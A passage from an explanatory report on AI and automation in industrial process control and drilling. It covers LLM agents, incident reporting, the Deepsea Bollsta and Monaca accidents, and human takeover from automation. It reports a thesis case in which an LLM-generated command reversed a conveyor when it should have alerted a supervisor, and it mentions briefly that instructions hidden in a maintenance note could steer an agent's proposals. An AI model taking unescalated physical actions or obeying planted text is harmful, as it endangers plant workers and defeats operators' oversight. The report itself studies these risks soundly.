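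A digital twin can still be useful when some of its numbers are wrong. In *An LLM-Assisted Multi-Agent Control Framework for Roll-to-Roll Manufacturing Systems*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents to retune the controller of a simulated machine that carries thin film over rollers. Although the model used for checking had physical properties that were wrong by 8–50%, the agents reduced the tension error by 56% in one test. But that model had the right structure, with every roller in place, whereas a blocked pipe or an unknown leak changes a plant's structure so that the twin no longer matches it.

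Evidence from a different kind of plant suggests that language models themselves do worse on unusual events. In *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart (Xia, 2026), agents had to choose the right command in 100 test cases for a laboratory production line that moves workpieces on conveyors. GPT-4o was right in all the routine cases but in only 41% of the exceptions, such as missing parts and failed sensors. In one case, a conveyor failed to move forward and the correct response was to alert a supervisor, but the generated command ran the conveyor backwards to clear a possible jam.

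Further training on examples from the production line raised GPT-4o's score on the exceptions to 100% but lowered another model's score from 19% to 9%. Xia recommends such training only where engineers can describe the range of situations the agent will meet, which they cannot do for a fault nobody has anticipated.

Alhazmi proposes checking sequences of actions and blocking the agent whenever the plant would stay within its limits without help. The agent would also hand over to a person or a preset safe mode when the plant stops behaving as predicted. In a small trial on four scenarios, the agent ran the plant the whole time with the original checker. This fell to 84.5% of the time with a simulation that did not include the disturbance, and to 41% with a cautious block on unnecessary actions, so operators would have to take over more often.

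### Distance from a working plant

None of these studies gave a language-model agent direct control of a working production plant. The closest were the two bench heaters and the Stuttgart production line, where people monitored the experiments continuously. Companies may have run trials without publishing them, but the published evidence for these agents is much weaker than the evidence for the learned valve controller at Yokkaichi, which has run a real column for years.

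Xia regards the agents as assistants whose decisions people should still review. Vyas and Mercangöz likewise expect them to recommend actions first and receive closed-loop authority later. The tutorial advises against using agents where a table of rules already covers the faults or the process needs a response within milliseconds.

A plant that installed such an agent would also have to manage changes to the language model, since a cloud provider may alter it without notice. The tutorial recommends recording the exact model version behind every decision and replaying a set of known faults after each update. It also warns that someone could influence the agent's proposals by hiding instructions in text it reads, such as a maintenance note.

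## What has gone wrong, and was AI involved?

By 2025, companies had reported no AI incidents to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, and Havtil had investigated none, according to principal engineer Elisabeth Lootz in Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*. Nobody had drawn up criteria for reporting such incidents, and she had seen no systematic reporting within the companies either. She regards this as a loss because learning from incidents has been crucial to safety in the oil industry.

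Norwegian operators must tell the regulator about well control incidents and unplanned disturbances to control systems. If a program's advice contributed to a kick, the operator would have to report the kick but, without criteria for AI, might never mention the program.

The accidents below involve conventional automation and human decisions. They still matter for AI control because a learning program depends on the same sensors and moves the same valves.

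### Which errors reach a report

*Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) is a report by the Norwegian research organisation SINTEF for the regulator. SINTEF interviewed 37 people in nine groups, from oil companies, drilling contractors and equipment suppliers, and held a workshop with eight industry representatives. The report is a translation of a Norwegian study from 2021, so the interviews came before most of the AI deployments in drilling described earlier. It covers automatic control and advisory software. It describes what people tend to report but gives no error rates.

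Companies report lost drilling time most systematically, partly because they want to know whose equipment caused it. They pay less attention to a fault that lets the rig keep working, such as a computer that needs restarting. The interviewees gave these examples:

| Companies usually report or record | Companies rarely or never report |
|---|---|
| a wrong configuration file or pressure profile | a mistyped value, or confusion over units or decimal points |
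| lost communication with the software that controls automated equipment | lost communication with support staff on land |
| a sensor failure that makes the crew override an anti-collision system | wrong limits received from another company |
| an automated function that someone forgot to switch back on after maintenance | some unexpected readings that people sort out by telephone |

Errors in numbers can be dangerous. Norwegians write one and a half as 1,5, so a program could read "1,500" as either one and a half or fifteen hundred. A controller will act on a wrong number whether it came from a faulty file or a typing mistake.

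Ottermo and colleagues also describe how a warning can go unreported. In their example, the measured volume of mud in the tanks rises above what a simulation of the well predicts. A data engineer radios the driller, who calls the mud engineer and then the supervisor. If they suspect that fluid is entering the well, they stop drilling, close the well in and record the event in the daily drilling report. If they blame a minor sensor fault, they may record it. If they decide that the simulation is inaccurate, they continue drilling, watch closely and probably report nothing. These missing reports matter for AI because a learned program can make a bad prediction without stopping or raising an alarm.

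Even a reported error may be hard to find later. Ottermo and colleagues found no separate category for incidents in control software and data, so these incidents may be filed under "other". They also mention an internal study of a Norwegian offshore facility, where more than half of the failure notices over six months listed the type of failure as "other" or "unknown". Anyone looking for AI errors in such records would have to read the free-text descriptions.

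Commercial interests can also affect the records. How a company classifies an incident can determine who has to put it right, and some interviewees described pressure to shift responsibility and cost. Suppliers sometimes hear that something went wrong but take no part in finding the cause, so the people best able to recognise a software error may never examine the incident.

The missing information often exists. Some rigs have a recorder that stores every command, reading and alarm, with a button for the driller to mark anything odd. Pressing it sends an email to the staff responsible, but no formal rule requires them to follow it up. Airlines use such data more systematically. An outside firm analyses the recordings after each flight and reports deviations to the airline. Ottermo and colleagues recommend more automatic reporting in drilling too, partly because extra forms would distract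 drillers from the well.

### How much an empty record proves

Ottermo and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from other industries that there are 50 to 100 near misses for every accident and perhaps 100 errors or unsafe conditions for every near miss, or up to 10,000 errors per accident. Nobody has measured this ratio for drilling software, but if it is similar, a company could learn from many errors before anyone gets hurt.

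Under-reporting can easily produce an empty record. Suppose each AI-related incident had a one-in-four chance of being reported to the regulator with AI named as a cause. After four incidents, the chance of an empty record would be 0.75⁴, or about 32%. If the chance of such a report were one in 20, the chance of an empty record would be about 81%.

The regulator would also need to know how long AI systems had been in control, because zero incidents in a thousand hours of closed-loop operation would mean little compared with zero in a million.

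The record is still useful evidence about major accidents. A blowout or a death would have led to an investigation, and investigators would probably have noticed a program that played an obvious part. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that no major offshore accident in Norway had clearly been caused by AI by 2025. The record is much weaker evidence about near misses and accidents in which a program played a small part.

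A fair assessment of automation would count the accidents it prevents as well as its failures, because leaving out either would bias the result. One supplier told SINTEF that its system had recorded up to 300 interventions between January and April 2021, each of which stopped an incident or a deviation. However, the supplier decided what to count, and most of these events might have ended harmlessly anyway.

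People also find it hard to judge how serious a near miss could have been. An interviewee gave the example of the hoist that raises and lowers the drill pipe. It can draw more power than the rest of the rig can supply, which could black out the rig. Someone who saw only a brief surge in power might not have realised this. The company added a limit on how fast the load can change.

### A valve that followed a failed sensor

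Well control remains one of the harder safety problems offshore. *Causal factors and measures for well control incidents* (2023), from Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil), notes that the potential for major accidents on the Norwegian shelf has declined steadily since 2005, but the contribution from well control incidents has barely changed.

Ottermo and colleagues mention one such incident, on the rig Mærsk Gallant, in which the automation itself lowered the pressure. A sensor failed and the automatic valve used for managed pressure drilling opened too far, leaving the pressure in the well too low until the crew understood what was happening.

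Their account is a single sentence and gives no date or pressures, but the numbers used earlier to explain managed pressure drilling can show how such a failure works. In that example, fluid enters the well below 5,400 psi, and with the pumps off the choke keeps the pressure at 5,600. Suppose a sensor fault then makes the reading 250 psi too high:

| | Back-pressure | Real pressure in the well | Sensor reading |
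|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 400 psi | 5,600 psi | 5,600 psi |
| When the sensor fails | 400 psi | 5,600 psi | 5,850 psi |
| After the controller opens the choke | 150 psi | 5,350 psi | 5,600 psi |

The controller brings the reading back to its setpoint, which lets the real pressure fall below the safe limit while the screen shows it on target. To discover the fault, the crew would have to compare the reading with another measurement, such as the volume of mud in the tanks, which rises during a kick.

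Nothing in the account of Mærsk Gallant suggests that AI was involved. An ordinary feedback controller would behave this way, and so would a learned controller that relied on the same sensor. A program that compared several measurements might detect the disagreement, but only if it had been designed or trained for that kind of fault.

In March 2015 the regulator, then called Petroleumstilsynet in Norwegian, audited managed pressure drilling on the same rig. Its *Rapport etter tilsyn med Statoil og Maersk Drilling Norge* (2015) found that the companies had applied lessons from one high-pressure exploration well to the next. But few people knew how much pressure the blowout preventer needed to cut through the pipe, and nobody had posted the figures on the drill floor. The report does not mention the sensor failure, but it shows that a crew can use advanced pressure control while lacking basic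 information about the equipment that has to take over if that control fails.

### Gas that looked like liquid

On the rig Deepsea Bollsta, people trusted a processed measurement that was wrong. On September 23, 2025, the rig was permanently plugging an old well for Equinor on the Troll field off Norway, with 114 people on board. The crew planned to cut a casing, a steel pipe that lines the well, 160 m below the seabed. If gas had collected behind the casing, the cut would release it into the well and up towards the rig.

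Two days earlier, a team had lowered a tool into the well to check the cement and look for gas. The tool uses sound to estimate the acoustic impedance of the material behind the casing:

acoustic impedance = density × speed of sound

For water, this is about 1,000 kg/m³ × 1,500 m/s, or 1.5 million units, written as 1.5 MRayl. For gas it is close to zero. The investigations by Havtil and the operator, in Equinor's *Well Control Incident Troll Q-21* (2026), show how gas came to look like liquid:

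1. The team calibrated the tool at a depth of 500 to 600 m, assuming that there was liquid behind the casing and that the reading should be 1.6 MRayl. The space actually contained gas.
2. The readings came out too low for liquid. Following the supplier's procedure, the team switched off a constant in the software that corrects for the curve of the casing. This raised the values by about 1.4 MRayl.
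3. The adjusted readings were still just outside the accepted range, but Equinor decided to use them.
4. Specialists on land interpreted the results without knowing that anyone could switch off the constant. They concluded that there was no gas behind the casing.

The low readings were evidence of gas, but the team treated them as an error in the tool and adjusted the software until the values roughly matched their assumption. A simple calculation shows what they could have inferred instead. Suppose they had initially put the chance of gas at 5%, and that a low reading would occur 90% of the time with gas and 10% of the time with liquid. The chance of gas after a low reading would be:

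(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

These percentages are invented. Liquid would still be the more likely explanation, but a one-in-three chance of gas would be far too high to justify cutting the casing without protection.

The mistake also led the crew to leave the blowout preventer open, when closing it could have limited the consequences. An Equinor rule required crews to close the preventer before any operation that might expose them to oil or gas too quickly for the preventer to respond. The rule's writers meant it to cover every shallow cut, but its users thought it did not apply if the measurements showed no gas.

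Havtil found several reasons why nobody corrected this. The planners did not know that crews had found gas behind the same size of casing elsewhere on the field. They had not ordered the extra part that would have let the cutting tool turn with the preventer closed. The work was also running ahead of schedule, and staff had to review and sign at least four detailed procedures the day before the accident. When someone raised the question of cutting with the preventer open, the group already believed there was no gas and did not discuss possible measurement errors in detail.

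Havtil's event log shows how little time remained after the cut:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| about 03:58 | The rig moved, which the crew took as a sign of a successful cut |
| 03:58:10 | Large amounts of liquid began pouring into the shaker room, where screens remove rock from the mud |
| 03:58:17 | The crew activated the diverter, which sends the flow overboard |
| 03:58:20 | The first gas detector raised an alarm |
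| 03:58:30 | The automatic shutdown began to disconnect equipment that could ignite the gas |
| 03:58:33 | The crew started to close the blowout preventer |
| 03:58:59 | The preventer closed, by Havtil's estimate |

It is uncertain when the preventer closed. Elsewhere in its report, Havtil gives the preventer's normal closing time as 45 seconds, which would mean it closed at 03:59:18. OEDigital's *Equinor Implements New BOP Rule After Deepsea Bollsta Gas Incident* reports that it closed after 71 seconds. By any of these figures, gas reached the rig before the preventer could stop it.

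About 930 kg of gas escaped. For three minutes, the concentration in the shaker room stayed above the level at which gas can burn. One worker suffered minor injuries while forcing a door open to escape. The gas did not ignite, but Havtil concluded that an explosion could have collapsed the shaker room and killed people.

AI does not appear among the causes in either investigation. People chose the calibration, accepted the readings and decided to cut. The main automatic functions were the gas detection and shutdown system and the software that processed the sound measurements. The shutdown system worked as designed, but the design included no gas detectors in a ventilation room and did not switch off some of the equipment there. The pressure drove air from the shaker room towards that room.

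Equinor and the regulator, Havtil, described the safeguards differently. Rune Nedregaard, Equinor's senior vice president for drilling and well, said that "all safety barriers functioned as intended", as JPT reported. According to Havtil's *Equinor Deepsea Bollsta investigation of well control incident*, the crew made the cut without functioning well control barriers. Nedregaard's statement is reasonable if it refers to equipment such as the gas detectors and the preventer, which operated as designed. Havtil considered whether the barriers could do their job in this situation, which is a more useful test of whether the cut was safe. The preventer takes 45 seconds to close, too long to stop gas released only 160 m below it, and the water in the well was too light to hold the gas back.

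Equinor has since required crews to close the preventer during shallow cuts and when pulling casing, regardless of how quickly it can close. This is safer than the old rule as its users understood it, because protection no longer depends on someone correctly ruling out gas. Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following North Sea Troll incident* reports that Havtil also ordered the company to act on its findings.

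Another serious gas release had occurred at Troll in 2016, on the rig Songa Endurance. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found that a test of the blowout preventer's connection to the well had probably opened and closed valves deeper down about six hours earlier, changing the condition of the barriers the test was supposed to help protect. Fluid leaked out of the well into the rock, and gas flowed in. The investigation's summary does not list AI or a faulty controller as a cause.

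Equinor reports that staff discussed the 2016 release while planning the work on Deepsea Bollsta. They apparently planned to close the preventer for a later step if there was gas under the seal at the top of the casing, but they did not apply the same caution to the cut.

### The wrong valve at Monaca

At Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania, the equipment carried out a mistaken command. The plant heats ethane in seven furnaces to make ethylene, a raw material for plastics. The process also leaves solid carbon, which collects in a trap. In June 2025 Shell had just cleaned the trap of Furnace 5 and was returning the furnace to service.

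gHale (2026), in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast*, summarises the investigation by the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB). For the cleaning, Shell had isolated the furnace by closing two motor-driven valves in a row. These separated it from a tower containing flammable gas from the furnaces that were still running. During the restart, a process control engineer opened a valve by mistake, which left both isolation valves open. Gas flowed backwards from the tower into the firebox, where small pilot flames were burning. It exploded six minutes after the mistaken command.

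The explosion broke a wall of the furnace, and 15 employees had to leave the area. CSB's *Shell Polymers Furnace Explosion and Fire* (2026) puts the damage at $95 million. Repairs took seven months.

The engineer had never done this task before, and the screen made the mistake easy to make. It showed three nearly identical valves on one diagram, with names that differed only in the last digit. The software did not ask for confirmation before opening a valve. The valves moved automatically, but only after a person chose the command. None of the causes that the CSB identified involved AI.

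The engineer gave the command through the safety instrumented system, which protects only against conditions its designers included in its logic. The system could open the valves, but nothing in it prevented gas from flowing back into an isolated furnace.

Shell's own hazard studies had identified backflow as a possible cause of a fatal explosion, and the company had 11 controls that it expected to prevent one. All 11 depended on people knowing and following the procedures, so one person's misunderstanding could defeat several of them at once. The company that licensed the furnace design had supplied a control panel with automatic protection, but Shell had not set it up for this part of the restart.

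The CSB recommended an engineered control that prevents backflow in every mode of operation. The control has to take account of whether the furnace is in service, because a simple ban on having both valves open would stop gas from leaving the furnace during production. The same applies to the rule checks on AI agents. To reject the engineer's command, a checker would have needed data showing that the furnace was isolated and that its pilots were lit.

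### Users who joined the project too late

Poor design can also cause problems well before any operator makes a mistake. *Human Factors and Design Principles for Safe Remote Operations in the Petroleum Sector* (Saghafian, Sætren and colleagues, 2025) cites a case described by Sætren and others in 2016, in which the designers of a new system had not involved its future users enough early on. According to the review, this led to the evacuation of an oil and gas platform, which stayed closed for several months.

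The review's brief account does not identify the equipment that failed or mention AI, so it is weak evidence about the dangers of any particular kind of automation. Saghafian and colleagues also found little empirical evidence on specific design measures in the industry, and their review covered only nine articles on petroleum.

Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective*, also draw on two drilling automation projects to argue that designers need to understand the work that people actually do. In the SINTEF interviews, some people complained that companies kept introducing systems without enough testing, and pointed out that there were no training requirements for automated systems. Two products that do the same job can have very different screens, so a driller who has mastered one may struggle with the other.

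SINTEF reviewed several industries and found that automation had generally succeeded where companies introduced it gradually, in well-defined areas and together with users. The learned controller at Yokkaichi followed this pattern, starting in advisory mode.

### What people believed, and how long they had

In each of the three cases with a known sequence of events, people or equipment acted on wrong information about the process. On Mærsk Gallant, it came from a failed sensor. On Deepsea Bollsta, it came from a wrong assumption in the calibration of a working tool. At Monaca, the confusion was over which valve the command would open, and no faulty measurement appears in the available accounts. Better sensors would therefore have helped in only some of these cases.

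AI could have helped or made things worse, depending on which data it received. A program that compared the raw sound readings with those expected for gas might have warned the team on Deepsea Bollsta, but one given only the adjusted readings would have relied on the same false information as the specialists on land. If its result had matched their conclusion, that could have made everyone more confident, although it would not have been independent evidence.

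The time people had to respond also differed greatly. At Monaca, six minutes passed between the command and the explosion, which may have been enough to close a valve if somebody had noticed the mistake. People often need time to understand what an automated system has done before they can act, and an alarm may not leave them enough. In the driller's cabin on Deepsea Bollsta, so many alarms sounded at once that the crew had trouble hearing one another.

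The crew there reacted within seconds, but too late to keep the gas off the rig. A faster operator or program could have started closing the preventer a little earlier, but the preventer would still have taken tens of seconds to close. The last good opportunity to correct the mistake came before the cutter started, when the people in charge still believed there was no gas.

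## Why do people struggle to take over from automation?

The crew on Deepsea Bollsta began closing the blowout preventer 23 seconds after liquid started pouring into the shaker room. They were doing the work themselves, and the sign of trouble was hard to miss. People who take over from automation often have neither advantage. Software may have run the process for hours without their input, and their first warning may be an alarm with several possible causes.

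Most research on this problem concerns conventional automation, much of it in aircraft, cars and laboratories. It is also relevant to AI control wherever a person has to step in when the program fails.

### The work that automation leaves

The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* by Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London. She observed that designers often regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. Operators end up watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Drilling Contractor (2024) describes similar leftover tasks on modern rigs. Some are small jobs that cost too much to automate, such as adjusting settings by hand because two systems do not work together. Others arise too rarely or irregularly to automate, such as responding to unexpected drilling conditions.

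Taking over requires skill with the controls. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the process settles quickly. Beginners overshoot and correct, so the process swings around its target. Bainbridge pointed out that this skill fades without use, and an expert who has only monitored the process for a long time may perform like a beginner. If a reactor's temperature starts to swing after the handoff, such an operator cannot easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last valve move was too large. The plant is also likely to be in an unusual state during a handoff, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

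Knowledge of the process also fades, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. The same could happen at Yokkaichi, where anyone hired since the AI took over has probably had little practice moving the column's valves.

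These problems don't mean that companies would be safer without automation. At a 2012 conference, the drilling consultant John Thorogood said that removing the variation between people can greatly increase efficiency. But the person in charge now controls the equipment through computers, and he warned that this person needs to understand the system far better when it malfunctions (Drilling Contractor, 2012). *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed Bainbridge's argument three decades later and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

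### Losing track while watching

Researchers call a person's grasp of what is happening situation awareness. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) divide it into perception, comprehension and projection. For example, a driller sees the mud tanks filling (perception), recognises a kick (comprehension) and expects gas at the surface (projection).

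Operators who run a process by hand build up an awareness of what it is doing as they work. According to Bainbridge, they remember their predictions and plans more than the raw readings. In some plants, they came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but a sudden handoff leaves no time for this.

Operators who only monitor an automated process have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

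Automatic control can also hide the early signs of a fault. Suppose deposits slowly build up on the cooling surface of a reactor with a setpoint of 80 °C. The control loop opens the cooling valve from 40% to 60%, then to 80%, and the temperature stays at 80 °C. The temperature begins to rise only once the valve is fully open and the loop can't add more cooling. An operator who watched only the temperature would see nothing wrong until then.

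In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants do a navigation task with help from an expert system (a program that gives advice in a specialised field) that then failed. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lost awareness because they shifted from actively working things out to passively receiving information.

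In a later experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) compared the effects of automating different parts of a task. They gave 30 people a changing simulated task and assigned each part (monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing one and carrying it out) to the person, the computer or both. Automating the last part improved performance most while the system worked, but when the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions recovered less well. This supports using advisory mode, though drilling companies have found that closing the loop brings further gains in speed.

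According to slides from the US National Academies, a 2013 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that situation awareness fell as the degree of automation rose, even while the automation was working well. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, however, describes the results of the few systematic studies it found as somewhat mixed. Short laboratory sessions also cannot show how years without practice affect an operator.

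The same pattern appears in offshore work. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues studied vessels that use computer-controlled thrusters to hold their position. They repeat a description of the operators' job as "99% boredom and 1% panic", and write that the system's complexity and high reliability, together with the operators' reactive role, reduce awareness and understanding.

### Confusion about what the system is doing

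*Drilling Automation: Potential for Human Error* (Iversen and colleagues, 2013) describes drilling simulations with several modes and levels of automation, run in a virtual test environment at the Norwegian research institute IRIS. According to Holen and colleagues' summary, the risk of error was correlated with the degree of automation. This study is more relevant to a rig than a navigation task is, but its evidence still comes from simulation.

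Iversen and colleagues were particularly interested in mode confusion, which arises when an automated system behaves differently than the operator expects and the operator does not notice or understand the difference. In the 1980s, a Gripen fighter jet crashed on a test flight because the pilot and the plane's computer were both trying to correct the same instability.

Their drilling example is a change to heavier mud, and invented numbers show how it could go wrong. Suppose the rock cracks at 5,800 psi, and a program limits the pumping rate to keep the calculated pressure at or below 5,750 psi. The old mud column supplies 5,200 psi, so the program allows up to 550 psi of friction. The crew then fills the well with mud that supplies 5,500 psi, but nobody enters the new mud weight. The program still allows 550 psi of friction, so the real pressure can reach 6,050 psi. With the right mud weight,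 it would have allowed only 250 psi. No component has failed, but the driller has relied on a limit that no longer protects the rock.

### What AI changes

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, has extended Bainbridge's argument to AI. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, starts from what she calls the automation conundrum. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. She then adds five ironies:

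1. AI is still not intelligent enough for many of the jobs people give it.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive it is, the less people understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder its limits and biases are to see.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

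The first irony is the most dated, because Endsley based it partly on the ChatGPT of early 2023 and AI models have become far more capable since. But according to her conundrum, this progress makes handoffs harder, because people step in less often and get less practice.

The second irony depends on how engineers build the controller. Endsley worries that operators' understanding of a system will go out of date if the system keeps learning. The policy at Yokkaichi appears to stay fixed between updates, but a new version could still behave in unfamiliar ways.

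For the third irony, Endsley cites evidence that people are poor judges of their own awareness. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were when tested. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency and 21% said they relied on it too much. A driller's confidence is therefore weak evidence of readiness to take over. Holen and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Sætren and Laumann that also found signs of overconfidence in a drilling crew, who saw little risk in a new automated system.

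AI advice can also distort the operator's judgement. According to Endsley, people tend to start from the system's recommendation and then look for information that agrees or disagrees with it, which encourages them to confirm it. If a program attributes a rise in the mud tank level to a faulty sensor, the driller may check the sensor's maintenance history before checking whether the well is flowing. A language-model agent could make this worse, because a fluent diagnosis may omit the source and age of its data and any conflicting readings.

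### Two projects on the drill floor

To study how these problems appear in practice, Holen and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals connected with two drilling automation projects, including staff from the oil company, the rig and the suppliers. Both projects involved decision support and partly automated monitoring, and one also put robots on the drill floor. The interviews come from research published in 2020, before most of the AI deployments in drilling described earlier.

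In some cases, one company supplied the screens in the driller's cabin, another the automated process control, and a third the robots. Each used its own logic and screen design, which confused crews, especially when alarms sounded. Suppliers had commercial reasons not to share details of their products. One of the two projects tried to avoid this by using a single supplier.

*Challenges and emerging practices in design of automation* (Vatn, Johnsen and Saghafian, 2023) reports similar complaints from 14 design experts in industry and research. One said that adding a support system was much easier than changing equipment already in operation, but that the new system then competed with everything already there.

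"Too many alarms" was a common complaint in the drilling interviews. New systems added alarms, and the projects did not always have the money or staff to integrate them with the existing ones. Crews found some alarms hard to interpret and had too little training in what they meant.

The widely used guideline EEMUA 191 is based on the assumption that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, according to Johnsen and Park. At that rate, an operator would need two hours to work through a fault that set off 12 such alarms in two minutes. When the Norwegian regulator audited alarm systems in 2021 and 2022, it had remarks about all but one of the installations.

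Some of the automated drilling systems also switched themselves off at their operating limits. The operator then had to choose the next step without a clear idea of what the system had been doing or why it had stopped. This handoff is particularly difficult because conditions are already unusual when the automation stops. The interviewees thought it would be a long time before the systems could really help in choosing what to do next.

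Companies paid attention to users late in their projects. Human factors experts said that companies often brought them in for the last 10% of a project, when they could no longer change the basic design. Some suppliers thought that robots made training unnecessary. No adequate standard defined the skills that crews needed, and companies sometimes sent untrained people offshore to use the systems because of shift rotations and staff shortages. Crew members wanted simulator practice in situations near the system's limits, but companies found simulators expensive.

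### Relying on a person to notice

Regulators have found that many companies count on human supervision without checking whether it will work. Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), all of Havtil, draw on audits and meetings with companies since 2018. Many of the experts and managers they met said their AI systems would be safe because a person would always be there to detect problems and step in. Yet many of the same people seemed unaware of research on the limits of monitoring.

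Lootz and colleagues found that projects often left out human factors experts and safety delegates, who represent the workforce on safety. User representatives sometimes joined late or concentrated on normal operation rather than on failures. Developers tended to assess one person working with one system, whereas a driller's cabin contains several people and many systems. Some suppliers did not tell buyers about updates, so a crew might have to take over from software that had changed without the crew knowing. However, Lootz and colleagues also met AI developers who knew a lot about major accidents and wanted to test their products properly.

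Many models reportedly reach an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90% in testing. Suppose a program gives 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. Ten errors get through if operators catch 90 of them, but 70 get through if their attention fades and they catch only 30. A safety assessment that assumes operators catch 90% of errors, without measuring whether they do, could underestimate the number of uncorrected errors by a factor of seven.

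Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), safety specialists at Equinor, raise a similar objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*. They write that proposed methods for managing AI risk rely too heavily on people as the ultimate barrier. These methods assume that human oversight is feasible, but they treat it as something that can fail because people trust the AI too much, lose skills or have unclear responsibilities.

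### What makes a handoff easier

Companies can reduce these problems, and some already have. SINTEF's *Automation and autonomous systems* (2021) reports encouraging results from introducing automation gradually, but they come from a broad comparison rather than a controlled test. Companies that introduce automation carefully may also manage other things well.

The interviews by Holen and colleagues include good examples. One supplier built a full-scale test site with the same robots as the rig, where crews could practise taking over by hand. In one project, a team visited the rigs afterwards to learn how crews used and understood the system. One project also involved users early, helped by a flexible budget that could cover unforeseen needs.

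The evidence for better displays is stronger. Endsley cites two large meta-analyses that found significant benefits from showing people what an automated system is doing, including better awareness and fewer problems in taking over. She recommends displaying the system's current mode, goals and planned actions, and how well it can handle the present situation. Long explanations are less useful in an emergency because nobody has time to read them.

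A badly designed aid can worsen an operator's performance. Bainbridge described a study in which performance fell when a computer helped the operator, who still made all the decisions and now had to check the computer as well. An aid is more likely to help if it removes work during a crisis. JPT's *Automation Reduces Human Error in Influx Detection and Well Control* describes a system that helps the driller detect a kick, position the pipe and prepare to close the well, with monitoring designed to reduce false alarms.

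Training has to cover both the process and the automation. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift or, if that is impossible, practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so she argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also noted that the most successful automation may need the most training, because its operators rarely have to step in.

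### A handoff during a gas influx

A worked example shows what takes time when a driller takes over from automation. Suppose gas starts to enter a well while an automated system controls the pressure. The system closes the choke in response, but after three minutes it reaches its pressure limit, sounds an alarm and returns control to the driller. The alarm could mean that gas has entered, that the choke is blocked or that a sensor has failed. The example compares a driller who has been following the well closely with one who has lost track of it. All the times below are invented, and gas enters at a steady two barrels a minute.

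| Stage | Driller following closely | Driller who has lost track |
|---|---|---|
| The system compensates for the gas | 3 min | 3 min |
| Noticing the handoff | 15 s | 1 min |
| Understanding that gas has entered | 1 min | 5 min |
| Positioning the pipe and closing the preventer | 1 min 30 s | 1 min 30 s |
| **Total** | **5 min 45 s** | **10 min 30 s** |
| **Gas in the well** | **11.5 barrels** | **21 barrels** |

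Both drillers use the same equipment and take the same action, but the second lets in almost twice as much gas. Most of the difference comes from the time needed to understand the problem. Doubling the speed of the final stage would save only 45 seconds.

A better display could let the driller start work sooner. If it warned after one minute that the choke was closing unusually far, the second driller would finish after 8 minutes 30 seconds. If simulator practice also cut the time needed to understand the situation from five minutes to two, the total would fall to 5 minutes 30 seconds, slightly less than the first driller needed.

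These invented times are not especially pessimistic. Johnsen and Park estimate that people can need ten minutes to observe, understand and act correctly in a crisis, which is longer than the second driller's seven and a half minutes after the handoff. They treat two minutes as an exceptional minimum, based on the pilots who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled its engines. Those pilots had long experience and an excellent cockpit layout. The ten-minute figure is based on the alarm guideline, not on measurements of drillers. The quick reaction on Deepsea Bollsta shows that people can respond much faster when the danger is obvious.

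Bainbridge concluded that the choice between manual and automatic shutdown should depend on how much time operators have to respond. Operators can shut a process down themselves if they can safely leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, frequent practice can make their first response almost automatic, which gives them time to think. Havtil describes a proposal by NORCE researchers to give operators more time by having the software hold the well in a temporary safe state during the handoff. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response essential. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process.

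## When do operators override automation, and does it help?

Many handoffs begin when the automation stops or reaches a limit. Operators also take control while it is still running, because they distrust it, find it a hindrance or have information it lacks. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Integrate people into process safety* (2026) defines an operator intervention as a corrective step taken after a deviation or alarm, and warns that a wrong or late response can trigger an incident instead of preventing one. A wrong or late override can also trigger an incident.

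### Ways to override a controller

Suppose a predictive controller runs a distillation column by adjusting the temperature at the top and the flow of heat at the bottom. An operator who dislikes its moves can switch a loop to manual and set the valve by hand. Less visibly, the operator can leave the controller on but narrow the limits on its moves, which engineers call clamping. If the program only gives advice, the operator can ignore it. Crews can also leave an automated function unused or bypass a protective one, such as the trip that shuts the column down at high pressure.

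| Override | Who can usually do it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a loop to manual | the operator on shift | a change of mode in the plant's log |
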